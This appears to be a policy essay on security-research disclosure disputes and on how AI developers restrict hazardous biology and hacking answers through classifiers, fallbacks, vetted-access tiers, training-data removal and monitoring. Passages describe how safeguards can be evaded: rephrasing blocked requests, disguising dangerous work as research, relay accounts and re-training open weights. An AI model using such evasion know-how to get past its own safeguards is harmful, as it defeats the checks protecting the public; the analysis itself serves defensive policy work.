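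Releasing an attack tool is riskier than demonstrating the attack on stage. People who watch a demonstration learn that the attack works but still have to build it themselves, while anyone who downloads a finished tool can use it, even with little expertise. Waiting for a patch before releasing the tool only partly reduces this risk, since many organisations are slow to install patches. The case for releasing a tool is strongest when defenders have no other way to find out whether they are exposed.

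Speakers may also face legal threats, even if they gave the affected company plenty of notice. In 2024 two researchers contacted the lock maker Digilock months before their DEF CON talk on electronic lockers. The day before the talk, the company demanded that they cancel it. It then withdrew the demand, and the talk went ahead. Black Hat has an arrangement with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, to give researchers free legal advice.

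### Michael Lynn and Cisco, 2005

Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found that an attacker could take control of Cisco routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Lynn was due to explain this at Black Hat on 27 July 2005. Cisco and ISS both tried to stop the talk.

The organisers appeared to give in at first. Cisco's representatives tore about 20 pages out of the conference books and demanded that nobody hand out the CDs, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages*. Lynn then resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway, and the audience cheered.

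The companies sued Lynn and Black Hat, and the next day a federal court barred both defendants from spreading the material further. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco argued that its complaint was that they had disclosed the flaw outside the established process and had illegally obtained proprietary information. The case settled within 24 hours. Zetter reported in *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (2005) that Lynn agreed to erase his research material and keep the details of the attack secret. Lynn's lawyer, Granick, recalled in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that FBI agents turned up hours after the lawyers had filed the settlement.

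The injunction bound Lynn and Black Hat but not other people who had the file, so the information still spread. In *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, Schneier (2005) tracked websites that carried copies of the slides. Some of these sites removed them after receiving legal letters.

It is less clear how dangerous the slides were. *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* (Loeb, 2005) reports that Cisco said it had fixed the flaw in April. TaoSecurity's *Jennifer Granick Speaks* (2005) quotes Granick as writing that the talk contained no attack code and that, by Lynn's account, Cisco's own staff had been unable to build an attack from the information. The bigger revelation was that an attacker could take over a router, when many people had assumed that an attacker could only crash it. Once Lynn had revealed this in his talk, removing pages from a book could not undo the disclosure.

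Black Hat did not change how it chose speakers. In a newsletter that November, its organiser wrote that he saw no workable alternative, and asked whether he was supposed to station people beside the stage with a hook to pull speakers off.

### The Boston subway, 2008

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to give a talk at DEF CON in August 2008 on weaknesses in the tickets and fare cards of Boston's public transport. They met the transport authority less than a week beforehand and said they would leave out details needed to travel free. The authority still sued them and MIT two days before the talk.

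A federal judge granted a temporary restraining order that Saturday, and the students did not give their talk on Sunday. DEF CON had already given attendees CDs with the slides. The students' confidential report contained details missing from the slides, and the authority made things worse by attaching the report to its public court papers.

Ten days later a second judge refused to extend the order. The authority had relied mainly on the federal computer-crime law, which the judge thought was unlikely to cover giving a talk, as opposed to sending harmful code to a computer. The authority later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

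The students were at fault for giving such short notice, since nobody could replace a city's fare cards in a week. But the order silenced the three students, who had intended to withhold the most useful details, and it gained the authority little time because the slides were already out and the fuller report was in a public court file.

### Car immobilisers, 2013

The third attempt succeeded for two years. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys meant to stop thieves from starting the engine. They told the chip's maker nine months before they planned to publish their paper at USENIX Security, an American conference, in August 2013.

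Volkswagen and the defence company Thales asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing their paper. Volkswagen offered to accept a version without the secret algorithm, but the researchers refused because they thought readers needed it to assess the work. They had obtained the algorithm from a program sold online since 2009. The judge thought the program's makers had probably acquired the algorithm improperly, and that the risk to millions of cars outweighed the researchers' freedom to publish at once. In June 2013 he granted a temporary injunction.

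The conference went ahead without the paper. After long negotiations, the researchers published it in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

This injunction held largely because it came about seven weeks before the conference, when there were no CDs to recall. The researchers also obeyed it. It is less clear whether it prevented any thefts. The maker could not send a software update to keys and cars already on the road, so two more years of secrecy mainly helped with the design of new models. Thieves could still buy the program that contained the algorithm, and owners were less likely to learn that their cars needed another lock.

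A Dutch court had decided a similar case the other way in 2008. It let Radboud researchers, including Garcia, publish their work on a chip used in transport cards, reasoning that any damage would come from the faulty chip, not the article about it.

### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, alarmed the computer security profession by adding controls related to *intrusion software*. The term covers software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections in order to take or alter data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The governments wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to regimes that used them against dissidents.

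The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected to the control on know-how because a detailed report of a flaw may include such know-how. A researcher who emailed such a report to a vendor abroad might need an export licence, and the vendor might need another to discuss it with engineers in a third country.

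Information already in the public domain was exempt, as it is under the export rules for biology. A researcher could therefore publish an attack without a licence but might need one to report it privately to the company that could fix it. This favoured full disclosure over the coordinated disclosure that governments generally prefer.

The arrangement has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into law. The European Union did so at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not put the draft into effect. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to comply with the controls in Japan. Entrants in the contest would have handed over new flaws to be fixed.

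The United States went back to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted two activities from the controls on know-how. *Vulnerability disclosure* covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. *Cyber incident response* covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. American rules containing both exemptions took effect in March 2022.

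Both exemptions depend on the recipient's role. A researcher can send an unpublished attack to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, without a licence under these controls. The same file could need a licence if the researcher sold it to a foreign broker, or sent it to a friend abroad who was not helping to fix the flaw.

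## How AI developers decide who gets hazardous answers

A researcher who reports a flaw to a software maker knows who will receive the report, but a company that runs an AI assistant often knows little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. When Anthropic released its most capable model to the public, it first dealt with this problem by restricting whole subjects for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer verified access to users and organisations they have vetted.

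### Blocking biology for everyone

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions to the model. The company had concluded that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had known the block would frustrate honest biologists. The alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while staff refined the safeguards.

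A smaller AI system called a *classifier* does the blocking by flagging requests and answers on hazardous subjects. Suppose a toxicologist at a drug company asks Fable 5 how part of a snake's venom lowers blood pressure. The question is reasonable because scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating such components. If the classifier flags the question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The toxicologist gets Opus's answer and a notice that the model has changed. This *fallback* usually inconveniences an honest user much less than a refusal would.

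A fallback from Fable to Opus can still be a nuisance. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may set off the classifier again, because the original question is still in the conversation. Opus also has safeguards and may block the question too. The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a toxicologist who only wants help with a spreadsheet could be switched to Opus because of the spreadsheet's contents.

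Anthropic uses similar classifiers for offensive hacking techniques, for attempts to copy Fable by collecting its output, and for a few tasks in building large language models. It charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for hacking requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic justifies the difference by saying that false alarms are rarer in biology. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but a toxicologist whose legitimate request is blocked also pays it, and pays separately for Opus's answer.

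### The safety margin

Anthropic trains the classifier on examples that its staff produce from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The classifier then has to handle requests that no rule describes exactly, and some of these will be more harmful than they look.

Suppose the classifier gave every request a hazard score from 0 to 100, and dual-use requests started at 60. If Anthropic blocked only scores of 60 or more, a harmful request that the classifier underrated at 55 would get through. Blocking everything from 40 up would catch it, but would also block many honest requests that score between 40 and 60. That band of probably harmless requests is the *safety margin*. In a post about its framework for Fable's safeguards, Anthropic says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models.

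For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests. A developer can achieve this by making the classifier better at telling similar requests apart, or by moving the boundary of what it blocks and accepting that more harmful requests will get through. Anthropic says the classifier did get better at telling requests apart, but it has not published figures showing how much of the improvement came from that.

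### What the 85% figure leaves out

The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology benefit most, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Toxicologists benefit little, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

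The figure counts fallbacks, so it does not show what share of biology requests still trigger one, and it is not broken down by type of user. If professionals had accounted for only a tenth of the fallbacks at launch, the total could have fallen by 85% even if they were still triggering as many as before.

A more serious omission is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate for either version. If the classifier had caught 99% of harmful requests before the revision and 95% afterwards, misses would have risen fivefold without changing the 85% figure. Anthropic may have a reason to keep the rate private, since attackers could use it to estimate how many attempts they need, but outsiders cannot judge the revision without it.

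Anthropic's definition of a false positive also makes the classifier look more accurate than it would to a professional. The company counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside its scope, and dual-use research is within its scope. If a virologist asks a legitimate question about virology and gets a fallback, that does not count as an error. The classifier could therefore have a false-positive rate of zero and still be useless to virologists. Anthropic is open about what it blocks, so this is hardly deceptive, but a low error rate for biology does not mean that a toxicologist can rely on the model for work.

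Even a better classifier cannot tell an honest scientist from an attacker when both send the same words. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To tell the scientist from the attacker in such cases, the developer has to know something about the sender.

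### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 together with Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two are the same underlying model. Their safeguards differ, so two customers can send the same question and get different treatment because of who they are.

The benchmark scores on that page show some of the tasks where Fable 5.2's safeguards intervene, because Anthropic gives only a Mythos 5.2 score for them. One is designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, which drug developers often need to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on that test. Two cybersecurity tests also have only a Mythos 5.2 score. The safeguards made very little difference on a broader test of scientific research by AI agents, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

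A physicist would therefore rarely encounter the safeguards, but a drug designer still would. The scores do not cover toxicology or virology directly, but Anthropic is unlikely to have lifted restrictions on those subjects while still restricting protein design. It also still sends life scientists who need advanced capabilities to its verification programme.

### Taking the material out of training

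Anthropic can put a classifier in front of Fable because it controls access to the model. A developer that releases open weights loses this control, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

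The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share it failed. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is programming and careful reasoning about how software behaves, and a developer can hardly remove those skills from a model that it sells for programming.

Someone could also put the material back by training the downloaded model on it, much as researchers restored some of Evo 2's ability with human viruses. Removal affects all users equally, so a hospital's security team loses as much as an intruder does and cannot apply to get the material back. For open weights, though, removal has an advantage over a classifier, because the person who downloads the model has to do some work to undo it but can simply leave a classifier out.

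### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting verified access for computer security in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for such work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose purpose is unclear. It could come from a programmer planning to repair a program or a thief planning to break into one.

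The pilot is meant to let security professionals do potentially high-risk work with fewer interruptions, based on their identity and other grounds for trusting them. Researchers and teams who need even more capable or permissive models can express interest in a separate invitation-only programme. More generally, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity.

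Trusted users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. They remain bound by OpenAI's usage policies, so they would presumably lose access after a serious breach.

The ban on unauthorised testing is hard to enforce through identity checks. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and these testers do much the same things as intruders, but with the owner's permission. OpenAI can confirm that a user is a penetration tester without learning whether a server's owner has agreed to a particular test.

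OpenAI favored opening access quickly because it expected many models with strong hacking abilities, including some with open weights, to be widely available soon. It argued that restrictions on its own models would then hold back defenders more than attackers. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on a hacking test, even after Moonshot's cuts, suggests that the prediction was sound.

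### A biology model trained to refuse less

OpenAI went further with biology. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, which OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's flagship models have automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time, but the company chose not to run them on this version. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but the main safeguard is OpenAI's choice of customers.

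OpenAI gives access to organisations, which must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, have a credible use for the model, and can supervise their staff and secure their systems. Companies and other non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should expose a front company. Government agencies have a separate route for work such as biodefence and preparing for epidemics.

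An approved organisation then decides which of its employees may use the model. It must limit access to people with a legitimate need, guard against misuse by insiders and remove anyone who no longer needs access. A scientist at an approved drug company may therefore never deal with OpenAI's reviewers. The select agent programme also leaves part of the vetting to employers, but only after the FBI has checked each person's records.

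OpenAI watches for misuse after granting access. It uses automated classifiers, unusual signs in an account and information from the customer, and a specialist sometimes reviews the activity. It also looks for use outside the approved purpose. If a company approved for cancer research began asking how a respiratory virus spreads, the mismatch could prompt a review even if each question looked harmless. OpenAI may then ask for an explanation, demand better security, narrow the access or end it.

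Without real-time blocking, these measures mostly take effect after the model has answered. Revoking an employee's access can prevent further dangerous answers, but the employee still has the information already received.

The model's scores help show how much OpenAI was risking. It beat GPT-5.5 by 27.5% to 25.1% on a test of medicinal chemistry, and by 63.2% to 55.8% on predicting and explaining the results of laboratory work. It did slightly worse on a test of fixing failed virology experiments, scoring 51.2% against 53.7%. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats.

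The largest gain on the risk tests was in tacit knowledge. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, introduced realistic mistakes and asked how to correct them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered 53.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. There were only 156 questions, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

For most tasks, customers get a modestly more capable model and far fewer refusals. OpenAI treated both models as having "High" biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical". Its own Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient.

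### Discovery and Research

OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind in two access tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. *Discovery* is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. *Research* is for frontier biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research.

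Discovery users get the existing Rosalind 5.5 model with additional safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research users. OpenAI therefore monitors users more closely when it has vetted them less thoroughly. That is a reasonable way to use limited checks, but the users with the most capable models get the least supervision, so mistakenly approving a Research customer could cause serious harm.

To apply, a verified member authorised to represent the organisation describes the research and the intended use. An owner or administrator must separately accept the terms before OpenAI activates access. A laboratory at an American university can apply through its lead scientist under a special academic plan. Approval does not extend to the university's other laboratories, even though their staff have the same kind of email address. By contrast, a university email address is enough to register for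 TOXBASE.

In both tiers, the organisation may use the model only for internal work. It may not share login details or offer the model to outsiders through its own product. A start-up could use GPT-Rosalind to look for a new drug, but could not sell other companies an assistant built on it.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for security professionals originally had one level. In an email to a successful applicant in early September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it would no longer block some dual-use work by default, including basic penetration testing and bug bounty hunting. The approval covered one account for one organisation, and Anthropic warned the applicant that monitoring would continue.

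In an earlier help article, Anthropic separated dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, from activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. Applicants could not get permission for the malicious activities through the ordinary form.

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* notes that people who have not been vetted can still use its generally available models to review code, look for flaws in their own programs and sort security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether an attack works. For that they need one of these tiers:

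| Tier | Who can apply | Who reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Anthropic, together with the US government |

An applicant describes their security work, gives details that let Anthropic verify them, and confirms that they have the security controls for the tier they want. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places each organisation in the highest tier that the information supports.

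A week and a half is faster than the months some NIH data committees take, but slow for security. A defender who first applied on 21 October, when PHP's emergency patches came out, might have waited until the 30th for a reply, and attackers had already taken over servers by then. Security teams therefore need to apply before an emergency.

Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose main business is not defence, or one whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities and whether the law could force the organisation to hand over access. The legal concern resembles Microsoft's worry about the Chinese members of its early-warning programme, but Anthropic treats the legal environment as one factor among several. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

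Approval normally covers work on the organisation's own software and systems, which is awkward for penetration testers, many of whom work for outside clients. Their firm must apply separately for each service, confirm six security commitments and have a company officer sign off the application. Its own staff must operate the model, and the client may receive only the finished work, such as a report or repaired code. As of October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that would let clients use the model through a tool, even if they could not give it instructions.

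### Logs, passwords and withdrawn access

Customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must let the company retain data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people also review what automated systems flag. The standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days.

A security firm has good reason to dislike data retention. Its conversations may describe unfixed flaws in a hospital's network, and a thief who broke into the stored records could exploit them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would still check it. Until that system is ready, some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention. The exemption protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic less to examine if one of their employees misuses the model.

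Vetting a user helps little if someone else steals the account. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access customers must use phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, strings of characters that let a program connect to the model. Anyone who copies a key can use it. Until the deadline, Anthropic makes each key expire after seven days.

Customers must follow the ordinary usage policy, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a grant. They can also lose access without having done anything wrong. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 after its launch, then restored it for a set of American organisations once the government had approved this and lifted export controls. The suspension also affected Fable 5, according to that model's launch page. A hospital that used the assistant in its defences would have needed another tool at short notice.

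### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Biologists waited longer for access than security professionals. In a 27 August 2026 post about support for scientists, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. The post also offered a plan for academic and non-profit laboratories whose leaders could prove their role, but members who worked in biology or chemistry were limited to Opus-class models. Anthropic knew these members were scientists but did not consider that enough to give them access to Fable for professional biology.

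The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Standard grants reportedly cover a whole team, while a grant for high-risk work covers one project. The toxicologist's team might get a standard grant for most of its work and need separate approval for a project on an especially dangerous toxin.

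If developers tie the riskiest access to a project instead of checking only the person, reviewers can ask whether a team's questions fit the project it described, and access can end when the project does. NIH's committees similarly approve one use of a patient dataset. The drawback is that researchers must apply again whenever their work changes direction, which happens often.

Mythos customers' data is retained for 30 days by default, and Anthropic describes the biology safeguards as more permissive, which implies that some remain. These may still stop a dangerous request if Anthropic approves the wrong person. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking, so users had fewer interruptions, but only the model's own refusals could stop such a request before an answer appeared.

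### One million requests

An invented example shows what developers gain and lose by vetting users. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests on hazardous subjects, 10 of them malicious. A classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the honest ones. About 20,000 honest requests are therefore blocked, and on average 0.5 malicious ones get an answer.

Now suppose the developer vets users and exempts those it approves from the classifier. The exemption covers 90% of the honest requests and, by mistake, one malicious request. The classifier still checks the other 100,000 or so honest requests and wrongly blocks about 2,000 of them. The exempt malicious request succeeds, and each of the other nine has a 5% chance of succeeding, so the expected total is 1.45 successful malicious requests.

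| Arrangement | Honest requests blocked | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Classifier with 85% fewer false flags, still catching 95% | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| Classifier with 85% fewer false flags, now catching 90% | 3,000 | 1 |
| Original classifier, with vetting that makes no mistakes | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Original classifier, with vetting that exempts one malicious request | 2,000 | 1.45 |
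| Original classifier, with vetting that approves one person who sends all ten | 2,000 | 10 |

With the classifier alone, only about one flagged request in 2,100 is malicious. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take one person about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Exempting vetted users cuts that to about a month, though someone should also check what those users do.

The vetting mistake almost triples the number of malicious requests that succeed. The developer avoids blocking about 18,000 honest users but gives roughly one more dangerous answer. That could be worthwhile for a common hacking technique, but it would be a terrible choice for help with a pandemic virus, even though the numbers are the same. Fallbacks weaken the case for taking the extra risk because they reduce the harm of blocking an honest user.

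The 90% exemption is generous, because many honest people will never apply. They ask such questions only occasionally or don't belong to an organisation that qualifies. If vetted users sent only 10% of the honest requests, the classifier would still block about 18,000 of them, and a single mistake would still raise the number of malicious successes to 1.45.

As the last row of the table shows, a classifier judges each request separately, while a mistake in vetting applies to everything the approved person asks. Attackers can also retry a blocked question in different words. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a developer could notice the pattern, but this is presumably the kind of attack Anthropic hopes to discourage by charging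 for blocked requests.

Developers could apply a looser classifier to approved users instead of exempting them completely. If it still caught half of their malicious requests, the single mistake would raise the average number of successes to 0.95 instead of 1.45. For the person who sends all ten requests, the classifier would cut the successes from ten to five. Monitoring could reduce the number further if it led the developer to close the account after the first two or three requests.

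## Professional practices that could work for AI assistants

A mistaken approval applies to everything the approved person asks, so AI developers have good reason to copy professional practices that make approvals narrower. Some tie access to an employer who knows the person, and others to a single project or a fixed period. Each practice depends on a condition that professionals take for granted, and it will suit an assistant only if the developer can recreate that condition. For example, a laboratory's inventory is useful because somebody can compare it with what is in the freezer.

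### Employers and named officers

Vouching works when the person who vouches has seen the applicant at work and will face consequences for misjudging them. An AI developer has usually never met the applicant, so it has to rely on somebody who has. In its plan for academic laboratories, for example, Anthropic verifies the lead scientist, who can then add the lab's other researchers.

OpenAI sets extra conditions for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models for biology with fewer restrictions. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer should name someone to oversee access and watch for misuse by insiders. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and must generally cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders bring claims over misuse of the customer's login details. That liability gives the customer a financial reason to choose users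 carefully.

The named person resembles the responsible official at a laboratory that holds select agents, but that official can inspect the agents directly. A named person who sees only a list of account holders can remove people who have left, but won't notice a suspicious change in what someone asks. This suggests that the named person also needs to see the conversations that the developer's monitoring flags. Scientists could fairly object to a rival in their own department reading their unpublished ideas, so the named person should probably work elsewhere in the organisation.

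Five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) give some idea of what vouching could achieve. In each, working scientists used Anthropic's models for research that could also support biological weapons, though Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One account was a relay through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Requiring an employer to set up accounts would make such a relay harder to run. But some of the scientists worked in credible or state-supported institutions, which presumably approved of their projects, and an employer's word gives little assurance when the employer is the source of the concern.

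Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that the cases do not establish a link to any weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists the context he would want, including the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and the funding source. A developer can collect this information from an applicant in advance but can hardly get it from an anonymous account mid-conversation.

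### Matching the checks to the hazard

Most biology questions are harmless, so strict checks on everyone would be wasteful. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January, proposes four levels of checking for specialised software that predicts or designs biological material.

A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone do harm. The level may be higher if the developers used new laboratory data, if the tool can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

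| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
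| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason |

To identify a user, the host checks an email address or phone number and looks for a relevant affiliation. If the user also needs a reason for access, the host may hold a video call or ask for official identification. It looks for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it checks documents such as a grant award, or asks someone else at the institution about the plans.

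From level 2 upwards, running the tool on the host's servers lowers the requirement by one step, because the host keeps control of the tool. Companies that run AI assistants already keep control this way. Hosting also helps scientists who lack powerful computers.

An assistant, however, does not belong at one level, because the same model may help a pupil with homework about proteins and then help a virologist with a dangerous pathogen. The level therefore has to depend on the request, although this is an inference from the framework and not part of it. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing which biology requests a model refuses, supports a similar approach. It recommends refusing to help anyone with the most hazardous category except researchers who are testing whether developers have removed it from the training data. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get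 help with a less hazardous category, though some restrictions on high-consequence select agents would remain. Anyone could get help with the "permit" category.

The evidence for the NTI framework comes from interviews and a workshop. Carter and Butchello studied six organisations that had restricted access to biological resources or considered it, then interviewed 15 more people. Smaller organisations worried about legal and hosting fees, while two American national laboratories reported little trouble paying for their systems. A large AI company has money and staff similar to the laboratories', but deals with far more people it doesn't know.

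Nobody has measured how many dangerous applicants the checks would stop or how many honest ones they would turn away. Carter and Butchello also acknowledge that no established method exists for assigning the risk levels.

The interviewees worried about fairness, because common signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions and may be harder for scientists in poorer countries to show. One interviewee wanted a person to weigh the evidence instead of leaving the decision to automated checks. Another said some scientists might refuse to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

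### What banks can teach biology

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose relying more on institutions. They argue that checking the content of biological designs is not enough on its own, because no software can reliably tell whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. Banks have a similar problem with payments that look ordinary, and they deal with it by identifying their customers and watching for unusual patterns.

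Under the proposal, a scientist applies for access through their institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the planned use. The host decides which institutions to trust and rejects anyone on certain government exclusion lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. Software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host also looks for suspicious patterns over time, but a person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

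For example, a scientist developing an influenza vaccine may generate designs that resemble parts of the virus. The software flags them, but a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project and lets the work continue. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes produced the same designs, the mismatch would lead to a closer review.

Comparing requests with a declared purpose should work well for assistants. Screening designs is harder to transfer because an assistant mostly produces ordinary prose, which software cannot simply compare with a database of pathogens, so a classifier would have to screen it. Assistants also cannot normally require institutional approval for access. Feldman and colleagues themselves distinguish specialised design tools from general chatbots, which many people outside research institutions use legitimately. It makes more sense for institutions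 to vouch for users who need extra help.

*Know Your Scientist* proposes a design based on an analogy with banks' checks on customers, but it includes no pilot or data on users. Feldman and colleagues note that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite these checks. This suggests that customers tolerate them, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent. A bank also sees where a payment goes, while an AI company usually doesn't know what someone does with an answer.

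Feldman and colleagues' most worrying suggestion is a shared list of banned users and institutions. It would stop someone expelled by one host from moving to another, but it would also spread mistakes. If an honest scientist uses ten tools, and each host independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly banning them, a shared list gives them about a 1% chance of losing access to all ten. The proposal leaves appeals and review times to each host, and nobody should set up a shared list before settling both.

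Institutions could sponsor independent researchers, but Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. This could penalise a researcher just because no university knows them. Carter and Butchello's approach is better here because it lets a host accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their controls. A government could set up a front institution, and a patient insider could mix harmful requests with legitimate work. The controls also wouldn't apply to models that people run on their own computers.

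### One project and an end date

Project approval works if somebody can tell when the work goes beyond what was approved. An NIH data committee depends heavily on what researchers report, but an AI developer can check each incoming request against the approved project. OpenAI already limits customers in its biology programme to the purposes described in their applications and requires them to report material changes.

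The comparison depends on an accurate description of the project. In one case Anthropic investigated, its classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Later research materials from the same effort emphasised that the changes removed biological functions. A developer should therefore ask for the plan that the institution's own safety committee reviewed, as well as the summary the applicant wrote for the developer. This recommendation is an inference from the case, and following it would not help if the committee had also received a misleading plan.

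Narrow approvals also create work. The select agent programme had 960 amendments in 2024, roughly four for each registered organisation. If AI customers changed their projects as often and each review took two weeks, they could spend eight weeks a year waiting. Developers could avoid much of this waiting by letting existing work continue during a review and listing in advance the small changes that need no approval.

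An end date is simpler to enforce, and it helps when an account is forgotten or stolen as well as when a project changes. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key that expired after seven days would have shortened their access by at least two weeks, unless they had also stolen its replacement.

### Logs in place of inventories

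A developer can log what an assistant tells each user, so that investigators can trace a leak or notice a worrying series of questions. This requires the developer to keep the log, connect it to a real person and make sure someone looks at the right parts. A log can't reveal that information has been copied the way a laboratory inventory can reveal that a vial is missing, because the original information is still there.

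Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that hid its conversations by using a service that retained no data. The operator regained access within days of a ban and later used accounts under new identities. Logs of those accounts would have been of limited use without a better check on who was opening the accounts.

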